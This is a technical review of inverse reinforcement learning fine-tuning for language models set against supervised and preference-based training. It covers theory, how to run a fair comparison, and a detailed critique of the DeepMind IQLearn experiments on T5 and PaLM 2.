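# Inverse reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models compared with supervised and preference-based training: the evidence on quality, diversity and robustness

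## The training methods and what each is claimed to improve

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of documents, and fine-tuning then adapts it to tasks such as answering questions or summarizing articles. Fine-tuning usually begins with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example answers from a person or a stronger model. The standard method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of each token in the example answers. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward, a numerical score on which the demonstrations do well, and trains the model to score well on it. Its proponents report better and more varied answers, fewer errors that build on earlier errors, and more tolerance of bad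 examples.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Both methods can be described in the terms of reinforcement learning, the study of how a system learns to act from scores. The state *s* is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action *a* is the next token. The model is the policy π, which gives each action a probability π(a|s). Taking an action appends the token to the text, so the current state and the action fully determine the next state. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses the prompt "The color of the sky". The action "is" adds one word to the state, the action "blue" adds another, and so on until the model picks an end marker or reaches the length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities π(a|s) of its tokens.

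SFT minimizes the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Supervised fine-tuning is called maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) in statistics and behaviour cloning in robotics. During training, the model only continues correct prefixes taken from demonstrations. In use, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

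*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the SFT loss as a special case of a policy-gradient update, a standard reinforcement learning step that makes an action more likely in proportion to its "advantage". An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average action. In SFT, the data never change and every token in every demonstration has an advantage of 1, so a number that determines the result of a calculation gets the same credit as the comma after it.

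SFT is also an offline method, meaning it learns only from the fixed demonstrations. Online methods also sample answers from the model during training. In robotics, that requires a robot or a simulator. In text, as Sun points out, the effect of every action is known in advance, so sampling requires only computing time. However, the developer lacks a way to score the samples.

### Training from preferences

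Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its scores from a second kind of data, in which people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score highly without drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs but does not need a separate reward model or sample answers during training. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model.

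Neither method is directly comparable to SFT, because preference pairs contain judgements that demonstrations don't. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics of these methods, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note that developers usually run RLHF after SFT and that the combination usually beats SFT alone. Some of that advantage comes from the extra data, so a comparison of algorithms has to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the algorithm.

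### Inverse reinforcement learning and its three families

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward and looks for a policy that scores well. IRL runs the other way, from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it, and then on to a policy. Zeng and colleagues write the problem for language models as

$$\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_r(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \pi_r=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

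Here *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, and π_ref the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. SFT also maximizes the quantity on the left, but without the condition on the right, which requires the policy to be the best available one under some reward.

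The three published approaches to this problem differ mainly in whether they sample from the model and how they use any samples.

The cheapest approach adds a penalty to the SFT loss and can stay offline. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work from Google DeepMind, start from an older algorithm called inverse soft-Q learning (IQLearn) and arrive at

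$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\lambda\,\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,v(s')\big)^2-\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The last term, −log π, is the SFT loss. In the squared term, *v(s)* is the value of the current state, an estimate of the reward still to come, and *v(s′)* is the value of the state after the token. The discount γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The method computes *v* without an extra network, as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the model's logits (the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities). After the final token, the value is zero. The expression inside the brackets is the reward that the model implicitly assigns to the token. The penalty is the square of this reward, and it is smallest when each token's log-probability matches the change in value from one state to the next. Matching them passes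 information about later tokens back to earlier ones. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives plain SFT.

The penalty's effect on the model's answers can be indirect. The sum v(s) + log π(a|s) equals the logit of the demonstrated token. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position does not change the SFT loss, since the softmax cancels it, but it does change the penalty. If each prefix in the data has only one continuation, a sufficiently flexible model could bring the penalty to zero by shifting those constants, without changing any token probability. With such data, the penalty can alter the model's answers only because the constants and the probabilities depend on the same parameters, or because training stops short of the minimum. When several demonstrations share a prefix and then diverge, the penalty acts on the probabilities directly.

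The second approach contrasts demonstrations with the model's own answers. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is the best-known example. The current model answers each prompt in the dataset, and each answer is paired with the demonstration, which is marked as preferred. The model trains on these pairs with a DPO-style loss, and the procedure repeats with the updated model. Zeng and colleagues show that SPIN follows from their IRL problem by the same shortcut that leads from RLHF to DPO. Without the shortcut, training alternates between teaching a reward model to score demonstrations above the language model's answers and using reinforcement learning to improve the language model against that reward. This requires more memory and more sampling. According to the tutorial, it is worthwhile because an explicit reward can score fresh answers that appear in no pair.

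In adversarial imitation, the reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish demonstrations from the model's output. The standard algorithm is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The model receives reward for text that the discriminator classifies as a demonstration, the discriminator trains again on the model's improved output, and the two steps repeat. Adversarial imitation is closely related to the contrast methods, and Zeng and colleagues describe their alternating scheme as a form of adversarial training.

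### Why a gain over SFT needs a cause

All of these methods have the same target, a model whose distribution over answers equals the demonstrator's. The SFT loss is lowest when the two distributions match. A contrast method also stops there, because no reward can separate two sets of answers with the same distribution, and a discriminator can do no better than guess. The extra condition in the IRL problem does not by itself change the target. Any policy π that gives only answers the starting model can produce is optimal under the reward β log(π/π_ref), so the condition excludes no such policy unless the reward model is too limited to express that reward.

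With unlimited demonstrations and a fully flexible model, SFT and IRL produce the same model unless extra terms are added to the objective. The usual addition is a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The bonus pushes the model towards more random answers than the demonstrator gave. A penalty on distance from the starting model pulls towards that model instead. Wulfmeier and colleagues introduce λ as the weight on entropy when they derive the offline IQLearn loss, so their method includes an entropy term even though the final formula does not show it.

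Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that minimizing the token-level SFT loss is equivalent to maximizing a form of the IQLearn objective. The proof assumes no discounting (γ = 1), deterministic appending of tokens, a value of zero at the end of the text, and no regularization of the reward beyond a linear term. The last assumption rules out the squared penalty. If offline IQLearn beats SFT, the improvement must come from that penalty (with its discount), because reinterpreting SFT as reward learning doesn't change the model that SFT produces.

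Wulfmeier and colleagues make the more general claim that IRL matches the states the demonstrator visits as well as the actions it takes. A robot can match the demonstrator's actions closely and still reach different states. In text, a state is just the sequence of earlier tokens, so a model that gets every token probability right also gets the states right. Sun shows that, when the mismatch is measured by KL divergence, matching the distribution of whole answers gives exactly the SFT loss, while matching the distribution of state-action pairs gives the SFT loss with heavier weights on early tokens.

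Any real difference must therefore come from departures from the ideal case. Demonstrations are finite, and SFT fits the available answers without specifying where the remaining probability should go. A penalty or a learned reward can distribute that probability differently. Models also have limited capacity, and when a model cannot match the demonstrator everywhere, the choice of divergence determines which errors it makes. SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something the demonstrator does, so the model spreads its probability to cover all of the demonstrator's behavior. The reverse KL divergence lets a model concentrate on a few of those behaviors. Sun shows that minimizing the reverse form requires samples from the model and, in practice, a discriminator. Regularization can also help by itself, though developers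 can often add it to SFT just as well. Training on the model's own samples exposes its mistakes, but the samples add no information about what the demonstrator would have done in those situations.

### The four claims

IRL is claimed to improve quality by producing better answers than SFT from the same demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues report task performance at least equal to SFT's, and Zeng and colleagues expect a learned reward to generalize better than copying tokens from the demonstrations. Both groups' explanations depend on the data being finite. If they are right, the advantage should shrink as the number of demonstrations grows.

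Wulfmeier and colleagues emphasize diversity most, claiming that IRL produces more varied answers at the same level of performance. They attribute this to regularization, which keeps the model from concentrating its probability on the few answers it has seen. However, an SFT loss with a well-chosen entropy term might have the same effect. The claim is also hard to extend to IRL as a whole, because methods that lean towards the reverse KL divergence should produce less variety than SFT. A diversity gain from offline IQLearn is therefore little evidence of one from GAIL or SPIN.

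Training a model on its own output is claimed to reduce exposure bias by teaching the model to cope with its own mistakes. Even for SFT, the theory of how errors accumulate is unsettled. Zeng and colleagues cite both the classical result that SFT's errors compound with length and a newer analysis in which exactly minimizing the SFT loss avoids this. The argument for training on the model's own output applies to the online methods, but offline IQLearn never trains on prefixes containing the model's mistakes, so any benefit would have to come indirectly, through the link between successive values.

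Of the claimed improvements, tolerance of noisy demonstrations has the least support in the methods' design. Each method treats the demonstrations as the standard to reach, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that marking every demonstration as preferred is reasonable only if the expert data are high quality. A discriminator that can recognize demonstrations by their errors will reward the model for making the same errors. Any tolerance would have to come from a penalty, or from a reward model too coarse to fit individual mistakes. This could average out scattered errors but would pass on any error that the demonstrator makes consistently.

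## How to set up a fair comparison and measure its outcome

SFT and IRL aim at the same distribution, so an experiment that compares them has to detect a fairly small effect. A different starting model, a poorly chosen learning rate, a change in how random the output is, or luck can produce a gap of the same size. A fair comparison has to rule these out.

### Training both sides

Both methods should start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) and use the same prompts and demonstrations. This is difficult because some IRL methods need preliminary training. Wulfmeier and colleagues started their GAIL runs on T5, a family of Google language models, from an SFT-trained checkpoint so that the model's answers would resemble the demonstrations from the outset. Such a run should be compared with an equal amount of further SFT from the same checkpoint.

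*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) holds the training data fixed to test why one method outperforms another. It compares two methods that use a verifier, a program that checks a final answer against the correct one. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples many answers, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, also learns from the wrong answers. GRPO gets no signal from a prompt when all its sampled answers are right or all are wrong, so in effect it trains only on prompts that the model sometimes solves. Earlier work had credited GRPO's advantage to this selection. Chaudhry therefore trained models with both methods on the same set of prompts, all of which the starting model sometimes solved. GRPO still led by 10.9 percentage points on held-out problems, and the selection did not improve rejection-sampling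 fine-tuning. For the one synthetic counting task and one small model tested, this rules out data selection as the explanation for GRPO's advantage.

The SFT baseline also needs its own search over learning rates and epochs (passes through the data). Identical settings may favor one method, since the best learning rate for one loss may be wrong for another. Wulfmeier and colleagues used the same rate, 10⁻⁴, for SFT and offline IQLearn. When only the baseline is tuned, tuning can't explain the other method's lead. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and epochs on each of three prompt sets for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, 27 runs in all, and ran GRPO on a single recipe taken from earlier work. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports five or six learning rates for a rival method and a single run of its own.

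The number of epochs matters most when demonstrations are few, because SFT then overfits and gets worse on new prompts. A penalty that slows overfitting will look like an improvement at the last training step even if SFT was just as good at its best step. Early stopping deals with this by choosing each method's checkpoint on validation data separate from the test data. In experiments with Google's PaLM 2 model, Wulfmeier and colleagues used early stopping for WMT22, an English-to-German translation dataset on which SFT was overfitting. They used the last checkpoint for their other two tasks, where they reported no overfitting.

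A second SFT baseline should add only the IRL method's regularizer, such as its entropy bonus or KL penalty. Such a baseline shows whether the rest of the method contributes anything. Wulfmeier and colleagues ran one that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)-\lambda\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

where *H* is the entropy of the next-token distribution. If this baseline does as well as offline IQLearn, then linking the values of successive tokens has added nothing. The search over λ should be as wide for the baseline as for the IRL method. Their GAIL runs also had a KL constraint, for which an entropy bonus is no substitute, so GAIL needs an SFT baseline with a KL penalty. SFT losses designed to preserve diversity would be harder to beat than either.

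### Measuring quality

For translations and summaries, the usual measures count words shared with a reference answer. BLEU is based on the share of an answer's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words, usually up to four) that also occur in the reference, with a deduction for answers that are too short. ROUGE puts more weight on how much of the reference the answer covers. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. These measures give correct paraphrases lower scores and can give a high score to a sentence with one wrong number. When Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, adjusted a model so that its BLEU score matched that of its training text, its sentences made little sense. To get consistently good sentences, they had to make the model favour likely words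 so strongly that its BLEU-5 score was twice that of the training text.

Exact-match accuracy is the share of problems on which the final answer equals the correct one. It ignores the reasoning and depends partly on whether the model puts its answer where the scoring program reads it. In one of Chaudhry's control runs, the model earned reward for finishing with an explicit answer, whether or not it was correct. Its accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, but its accuracy when the most probable token was chosen at every step fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. An IRL method that copies the layout of the demonstrations more reliably than SFT could show the same kind of gain without being better at solving the problems.

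A judge win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers one model's answer to another's. If the judge prefers long answers, longer answers will raise a model's win rate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, add that judges' preferences are probably not transitive. One model can do better than a second against a common opponent and still lose to the second model directly, so the judge should compare the SFT and IRL answers with each other.

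The evaluator should not have been used to select the demonstrations or provide the reward. A model trained to score well on an evaluator will do so whether or not its answers have improved, so a discriminator's score is not evidence for adversarial imitation. SFT can have the same advantage. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeatedly refined its training answers until they passed the same evaluation that later graded the models. That is reasonable for comparing SFT settings with one another, as the paper does, but it would favor the SFT model in a comparison with a model trained on other data.

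### Measuring diversity

Self-BLEU scores each of a model's outputs with BLEU, using its other outputs as the references, and averages the results, so a high value means low diversity. The outputs may be several answers to one prompt or answers to different prompts, but only the first version tests whether the model can give different answers to the same prompt. Token entropy is the average over positions of −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It depends only on the token probabilities, so it does not measure differences in meaning. It is also a poor measure of diversity for a method with an entropy bonus, because the bonus raises it directly.

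Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that measures based on entropy or vocabulary can rate random text as highly diverse. They instead use recall, the share of a reference distribution (such as human text) that the model's output covers. The matching quality measure is precision, the share of the model's output that is plausible under the reference distribution.

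Semantic diversity measures how much answers differ in meaning. A second model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the average distance between the vectors or the number of clusters they form. Paraphrases therefore add little to the score, but the result depends on the second model, and wrong answers add as much diversity as right ones.

For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. With *n* samples, *c* of them correct, the usual estimate is

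$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Variety raises this score only when it leads to correct answers, although lucky guesses also count when *k* is large. A model that is much more accurate on a single try can still score lower. Chaudhry's GRPO models got 70.1% to 77.1% of single samples right, against 42.5% for the starting model. With 64 tries at each of 100 problems, the starting model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%.

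### Comparing across temperatures

Diversity also depends on the temperature *T*, which the user sets when generating text. The model divides its logits by *T* before the softmax, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. Raising *T* makes the text more varied but also adds mistakes. Fine-tuning can flatten or sharpen the probabilities in the same way, and a method that does only this has no advantage over SFT sampled at a different temperature.

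In an invented example, a prompt has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The SFT model gives them probabilities of 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. The IRL model gives them 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Quality is the chance of a right answer, and diversity is the chance that two independently sampled answers differ.

| Temperature | SFT quality | SFT diversity | IRL quality | IRL diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
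| 0.5 | 99.6% | 12% | 95% | 38% |
| 1 | 95% | 38% | 86% | 57% |
| 2 | 86% | 57% | 77% | 64% |

The IRL model's probabilities are the rescaled square roots of the SFT model's, so at temperature 1 it behaves identically to the SFT model at temperature 2. It looks far more diverse when both are sampled at temperature 1, but the two models lie on the same quality-diversity front, the curve of the best quality available at each level of diversity. A model with probabilities of 10/21, 10/21 and 1/21 would be a real improvement, because it would be right 95% of the time, as the SFT model is at temperature 1, while two answers sampled from it would differ 54% of the time. The SFT model can't reach that combination of quality and diversity at any temperature.

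Caccia and colleagues used this argument against an earlier generation of adversarial methods. To try to fix exposure bias, researchers had trained text generators as generative adversarial networks (GANs), which use a discriminator, as GAIL does. Many reported better samples than those from maximum likelihood training. On a common synthetic test, where lower scores are better, the maximum likelihood model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, and four competing methods scored between 6.91 and 8.74. The best of the four was an IRL method. Lowering the maximum likelihood model's temperature to 0.4 brought its score down to 5.50.

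That result alone proves little, because a model that repeats one likely sentence does even better on this test. Caccia and colleagues therefore plotted quality against diversity over a range of temperatures, for the synthetic data and for news sentences. The likelihood model beat the GANs on quality at every level of diversity. One related method, cooperative training, matched it on the synthetic data but not on the news. They tuned their own GAN with 300 trials and the likelihood model with only 50. They also found that entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, so the GANs' samples had become better by becoming less varied.

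*Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also found likelihood training ahead, using measures that combine the two properties. Later GANs did better. In *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), the winner depended on the measure, and *ColdGANs* (2020) reported two adversarial variants that beat likelihood training along the whole curve. These earlier results are a reason to require the sweep for any adversarial method, but they don't show how a modern one will perform.

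A temperature sweep has limits as a test because raising the temperature often lowers recall, as Verine and colleagues show. The softmax leaves some probability on every token, including the many that make no sense in context, and a high temperature raises the probability of these tokens. An SFT model that has lost variety may therefore be unable to regain it, and a method that kept the variety would have a real advantage. Comparing the models at equal quality, each at its best temperature, can reveal that advantage.

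Both methods should also be tested with the same number of settings, because the best of many noisy scores tends to rise with the number of tries. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined min-p, a token-selection rule that its inventors said improved both quality and diversity. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, min-p's advantage largely disappeared when it and its competitors had the same number of settings. The original tests with a judge had used about twice as many settings for min-p as for its closest competitor.

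### How large a gap must be

Part of any gap is luck in which questions the test happens to contain. For answers marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions as

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*. At 32% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.32 × 0.68 / 1319) = 0.0128, or about 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 2.5 points either way. If two models with similar scores had answered separate sets of questions of this size, the standard error of the gap would be √2 times that of a single score, and the gap would have to exceed about 3.6 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

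When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question gives a more precise test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the standard error of this paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. For a score of 32% on GSM8K, that makes the threshold for a significant difference about 2.5 points. Averaging several sampled answers per question lowers it further. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of a score, and averaging more can remove at most two-thirds of the original variance.

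None of these formulas accounts for random variation between training runs. The random seed controls choices such as the order of the data, and its effect varies widely between experiments. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, found standard deviations across three seeds of 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or the recipe. That paper estimates that it would take about 11 seeds per method to confirm its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points.

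Wulfmeier and colleagues used three seeds and drew error bars of one standard error. If the three results are normally distributed, such a bar contains the true mean only about 58% of the time, and a 95% interval must extend 4.3 standard errors on either side of the measured mean. With three seeds, a researcher can spot a wildly unstable method but can't confirm a gain of a point or two unless the runs agree closely.

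It also helps to decide beforehand what will count as a gain. Chaudhry required a gap of more than twice the standard deviation between seeds, and a gap in the same direction on a second, harder test. This guards against picking out favourable results afterwards, which is easy when there are many. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 5 of 12 comparisons in the first human study of min-p favoured min-p at the usual 5% level, but only one remained significant after correcting for the 12 tests.

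### Checklist

- Start both methods from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and demonstrations, and count sampling and reward training in the compute budget.
- Tune the SFT baseline's learning rate and epochs, and choose every checkpoint on validation data.
- Run SFT with the IRL method's entropy bonus or KL penalty alone.
- Sweep the temperature for both models, with equally many settings, and compare diversity at equal quality.
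- Use an evaluator that neither selected the data nor gave reward, and at least one diversity measure that nonsense can't raise.
- Report every seed and a paired standard error, and set the size of gap that counts before training.

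## Offline inverse RL against supervised fine-tuning: the Google DeepMind experiments

The main evidence for offline IRL fine-tuning comes from experiments that Wulfmeier and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. In the abstract they claim "clear advantages" for IRL, above all in keeping answers varied while maximizing task performance. In the results section they are more modest about quality, calling the gains on T5 "small but notable". They report larger gains in diversity.

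### Two sets of runs

One set of runs used T5 models in three sizes (base, large and XL), from 250 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K and XSUM, in which the model summarizes a news article in one sentence. Earlier work on IQLearn for language had trained only adapters, which are small modules added to the model. Wulfmeier and colleagues instead updated all of each model's parameters, to keep the effects of adapters out of the comparison. They ran SFT, SFT with an entropy bonus, offline IQLearn and GAIL, with several regularization strengths. The IRL runs began with a short warm-up of plain SFT.

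The other set used Gecko, the smallest model in the PaLM 2 family. The tasks were GSM8K, WMT22 (285 million English-German sentence pairs) and TLDR (summarizing Reddit posts). To reduce computation, the researchers fixed λ in the main runs at 0.5 for GSM8K and TLDR and 0.1 for WMT22, and varied the sampling temperature instead.

| | T5 | PaLM 2 Gecko |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | XSUM, GSM8K | TLDR, GSM8K, WMT22 |
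| Methods | SFT, SFT with entropy bonus, offline IQLearn, GAIL | SFT, offline IQLearn |
| What varies along the plots | Regularization strength | Temperature |
| What the plots compare | Task score and diversity | Task score only |

The T5 plots show quality against diversity, but they trace SFT's front by varying its entropy bonus, not the temperature. (The researchers remark that IQLearn also beat SFT at varying temperatures on T5.) The PaLM 2 curves vary the temperature, but they don't show diversity or include an SFT run with an entropy bonus. A full test of the diversity claim would need to plot quality against diversity while varying both the temperature and SFT's entropy bonus in one experiment.

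### T5: small gains in quality, larger ones in diversity

On T5, offline IQLearn scored at least as well as SFT and produced more varied text, as measured by a lower Self-BLEU. The improvement in quality was clearer on GSM8K than on XSUM. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that worked maths solutions share a specific structure, which IRL can exploit better than SFT can. They did not test this explanation separately.

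The results are shown in scatter plots, so the exact size of each gain is hard to read, but accuracy was clearly low. T5 base solved fewer than 14% of GSM8K problems when a calculator did the arithmetic it wrote out, and fewer than 7% without one. At 10% accuracy on 1,319 problems, the standard error is about 0.8 points. A gap between single runs of the two methods would need to exceed about 2.3 points to be statistically significant, or about 1.6 points, a sixth of the score, if they were compared question by question. Averaging three seeds helps somewhat, but a small gain at this level of accuracy is still weak evidence, and models that fail on nearly nine problems in ten are an odd choice for measuring improvements in reasoning.

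The diversity result is more interesting, partly because quality did not fall. Merely flattening the model's probabilities would normally increase variety but also cause more mistakes. The researchers also found that larger models scored better but produced less varied text, so a method that preserves variety may be more useful as models grow.

The paper is unclear about whether its Self-BLEU scores compare several answers to one prompt or to different prompts. If the prompts differed, a lower score could just mean that the summaries rely less on stock phrases. The researchers also plotted token entropy, but an entropy term in the training objective can directly raise token entropy.

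### What the entropy control rules out

The best feature of the T5 experiments is the SFT baseline with an entropy bonus. IQLearn's derivation includes an entropy term, and this baseline tests whether that term alone, without the link between successive tokens, could explain the variety of IQLearn's outputs. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the bonus alone did not reproduce IQLearn's results. SFT's accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply as the bonus grew. On XSUM, a weight of 0.1 lowered the large SFT and GAIL models' scores so much that they fell outside the plots.

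A short calculation shows why the collapse is so abrupt. Take a position where only one next token is right, and suppose the model is flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss. If *N* wrong tokens share the remaining probability equally, the probability *p* of the right token satisfies

$$\frac{1-p}{p}=N\,e^{-1/(\lambda p)}.$$

The bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over all of the roughly 32,000 tokens in T5's vocabulary, sensible or not. With λ = 0.05, the wrong tokens together get about 0.007% of the probability, which does no visible harm. With λ = 0.1, they get 17%, and a 20-token summary would have more than a 97% chance of containing at least one.

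The entropy-bonus control rules out the simplest explanation for IQLearn's combination of quality and diversity, that any pressure towards higher token entropy would produce it. The researchers suggest instead that IQLearn works on the entropy of complete answers, while the bonus works on one token at a time. But the control is fairly easy to beat. Raising the temperature of an ordinary SFT model is a gentler way to add variety, since it favors alternatives to which the model already gives higher probability. A quality-diversity front traced with the entropy bonus may therefore understate what SFT can do. The useful range of the bonus is also narrow, so a coarse search could miss its best setting. Equal values of λ do not mean equal strength in the two methods, because in offline IQLearn λ multiplies a squared penalty rather than an explicit entropy term.

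The T5 plots also include GAIL, which needed considerable stabilizing, including an added SFT loss on XSUM. Its results provide little evidence about offline IQLearn.

### PaLM 2: an advantage at low temperature

On PaLM 2, Wulfmeier and colleagues report improvements over SFT on all three tasks, with IQLearn scoring higher at low temperatures. They acknowledge that SFT covers part of the front at lower accuracies.

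The low-temperature advantage is useful evidence about quality. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens' probabilities, and near zero the model picks the most likely token at every step. A method that only flattened or sharpened the SFT model's probabilities would therefore give the same answers as SFT near zero. If IQLearn scores higher at low temperature, it must have changed which token is most likely in at least some positions.

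The same fact limits what the result can show about diversity. Near zero temperature, a model gives almost the same answer every time, however it was trained. Variety matters at higher temperatures, where accuracy falls, and SFT's points on the front are roughly in that range. The PaLM 2 curves are therefore stronger evidence for better answers than for more varied ones, while the reverse is true of the T5 plots.

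For WMT22, the researchers also tried beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial translations as it generates and returns the one with the best overall score. It can find good translations whose first words looked unlikely. IQLearn depended on beam search less than SFT did, which the researchers attribute to the way the penalty links successive tokens. That explanation is plausible, but a better-regularized SFT model might also depend less on beam search, so the finding does not show that the link is the cause.

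### The WMT22 table

The most exact numbers are in an appendix table for English-to-German translation, where Wulfmeier and colleagues varied λ widely and decoded with a beam of four. The rows below are from runs that used no samples from the model. "Development" is the validation set, and the last column is the gain in test BLEU over SFT.

| λ | Development BLEU | Test BLEU | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
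| 0 (SFT) | 26.92 | 32.34 | – |
| 0.05 | 29.14 | 34.84 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 28.93 | 34.51 | 2.17 |
| 0.3 | 29.07 | 34.79 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | 29.20 | 34.63 | 2.29 |
| 0.7 | 28.89 | 35.68 | 3.34 |
| 0.9 | 28.89 | 34.35 | 2.01 |
| 1.0 | 28.92 | 33.69 | 1.35 |

The fair test score for IQLearn is 34.63, a gain of 2.29 points, because λ = 0.5 has the best development score and a developer would have chosen it without looking at the test set. The higher score of 35.68 at λ = 0.7 is probably luck. That setting ties for the lowest development score of the seven, and its high test score did not repeat when the researchers mixed in some of the model's own samples (with a mixing weight of 0.1). It then scored 34.17, the lowest test score of any IQLearn setting in that group.

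The researchers report a gain of "up to +2.16 BLEU" in the text, which does not clearly follow from the table. Without mixed-in samples, the largest gain is 3.34, and the gain at the λ chosen by development score is 2.29. A gain of 2.16 does match a run with mixed-in samples, which scored 34.50 against 32.34 for SFT. The difference between 2.16 and 2.29 hardly changes the size of the effect, but anyone citing the result should take the number from the table and state how they chose the row.

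The table has no error bars, but the three rows with λ = 0 give a rough estimate of the variation between runs. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty, which is the only term that uses mixed-in samples, so all three rows are SFT whatever their mixing weight. Their test scores are 32.34, 32.77 and 32.31, a spread of about half a point. All 17 IQLearn rows, with and without mixed-in samples, score 33.69 or more. Random variation between runs is therefore a poor explanation for IQLearn's lead over this SFT baseline, although it could easily account for most of the differences among the IQLearn settings.

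A person would probably prefer the IQLearn translations overall. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) checked BLEU against human judgements of 6,530 pairs of translation systems. At a gap of 2.34 BLEU points, the metric and the human judges agreed on the better system for about 80% of pairs. Agreement depended heavily on how closely the systems were related. At a gap of 2 points, it was about 90% for a system and its own modified version, but about 55%, barely above chance, for unrelated systems. SFT and IQLearn started from the same PaLM 2 checkpoint with the same data, so the 90% figure is the better guide.

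The size of the improvement is still uncertain, since agreement on which system is better does not establish how much better it is. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that about a quarter of system pairs 3 to 5 BLEU points apart were of similar quality according to human ratings. Scores from a neural metric would have helped, because the best of these metrics agreed with human judgments far more reliably than BLEU did in the data of Kocmi and colleagues.

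### Does the penalty link tokens or just regularize?

Setting the penalty weight λ to 0.05 improves the development score by 2.22 points, against 2.28 at the best setting, and raising the weight tenfold adds almost nothing. Nearly any amount of penalty therefore seems to be enough. If the benefit came from passing information backwards through the text, one might expect a stronger link to help more, at least up to some point.

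One explanation is that a model can reduce the penalty by adding a constant to all the logits at a position. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that the starting model's constants can be arbitrarily wrong as estimates of value, so training has to correct them. Once training with a small λ has done this, a larger λ may have little left to correct. The translations would then improve because correcting the constants also changes shared parameters, and the effect of those changes could amount to ordinary regularization.

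SFT's overfitting on WMT22 supports the same conclusion, since a penalty that slows overfitting would produce this kind of jump between λ = 0 and any positive value. The researchers' early stopping does not remove the advantage, because it halts useful learning as well as harmful learning, while a good penalty can suppress the harmful part and let the rest continue.

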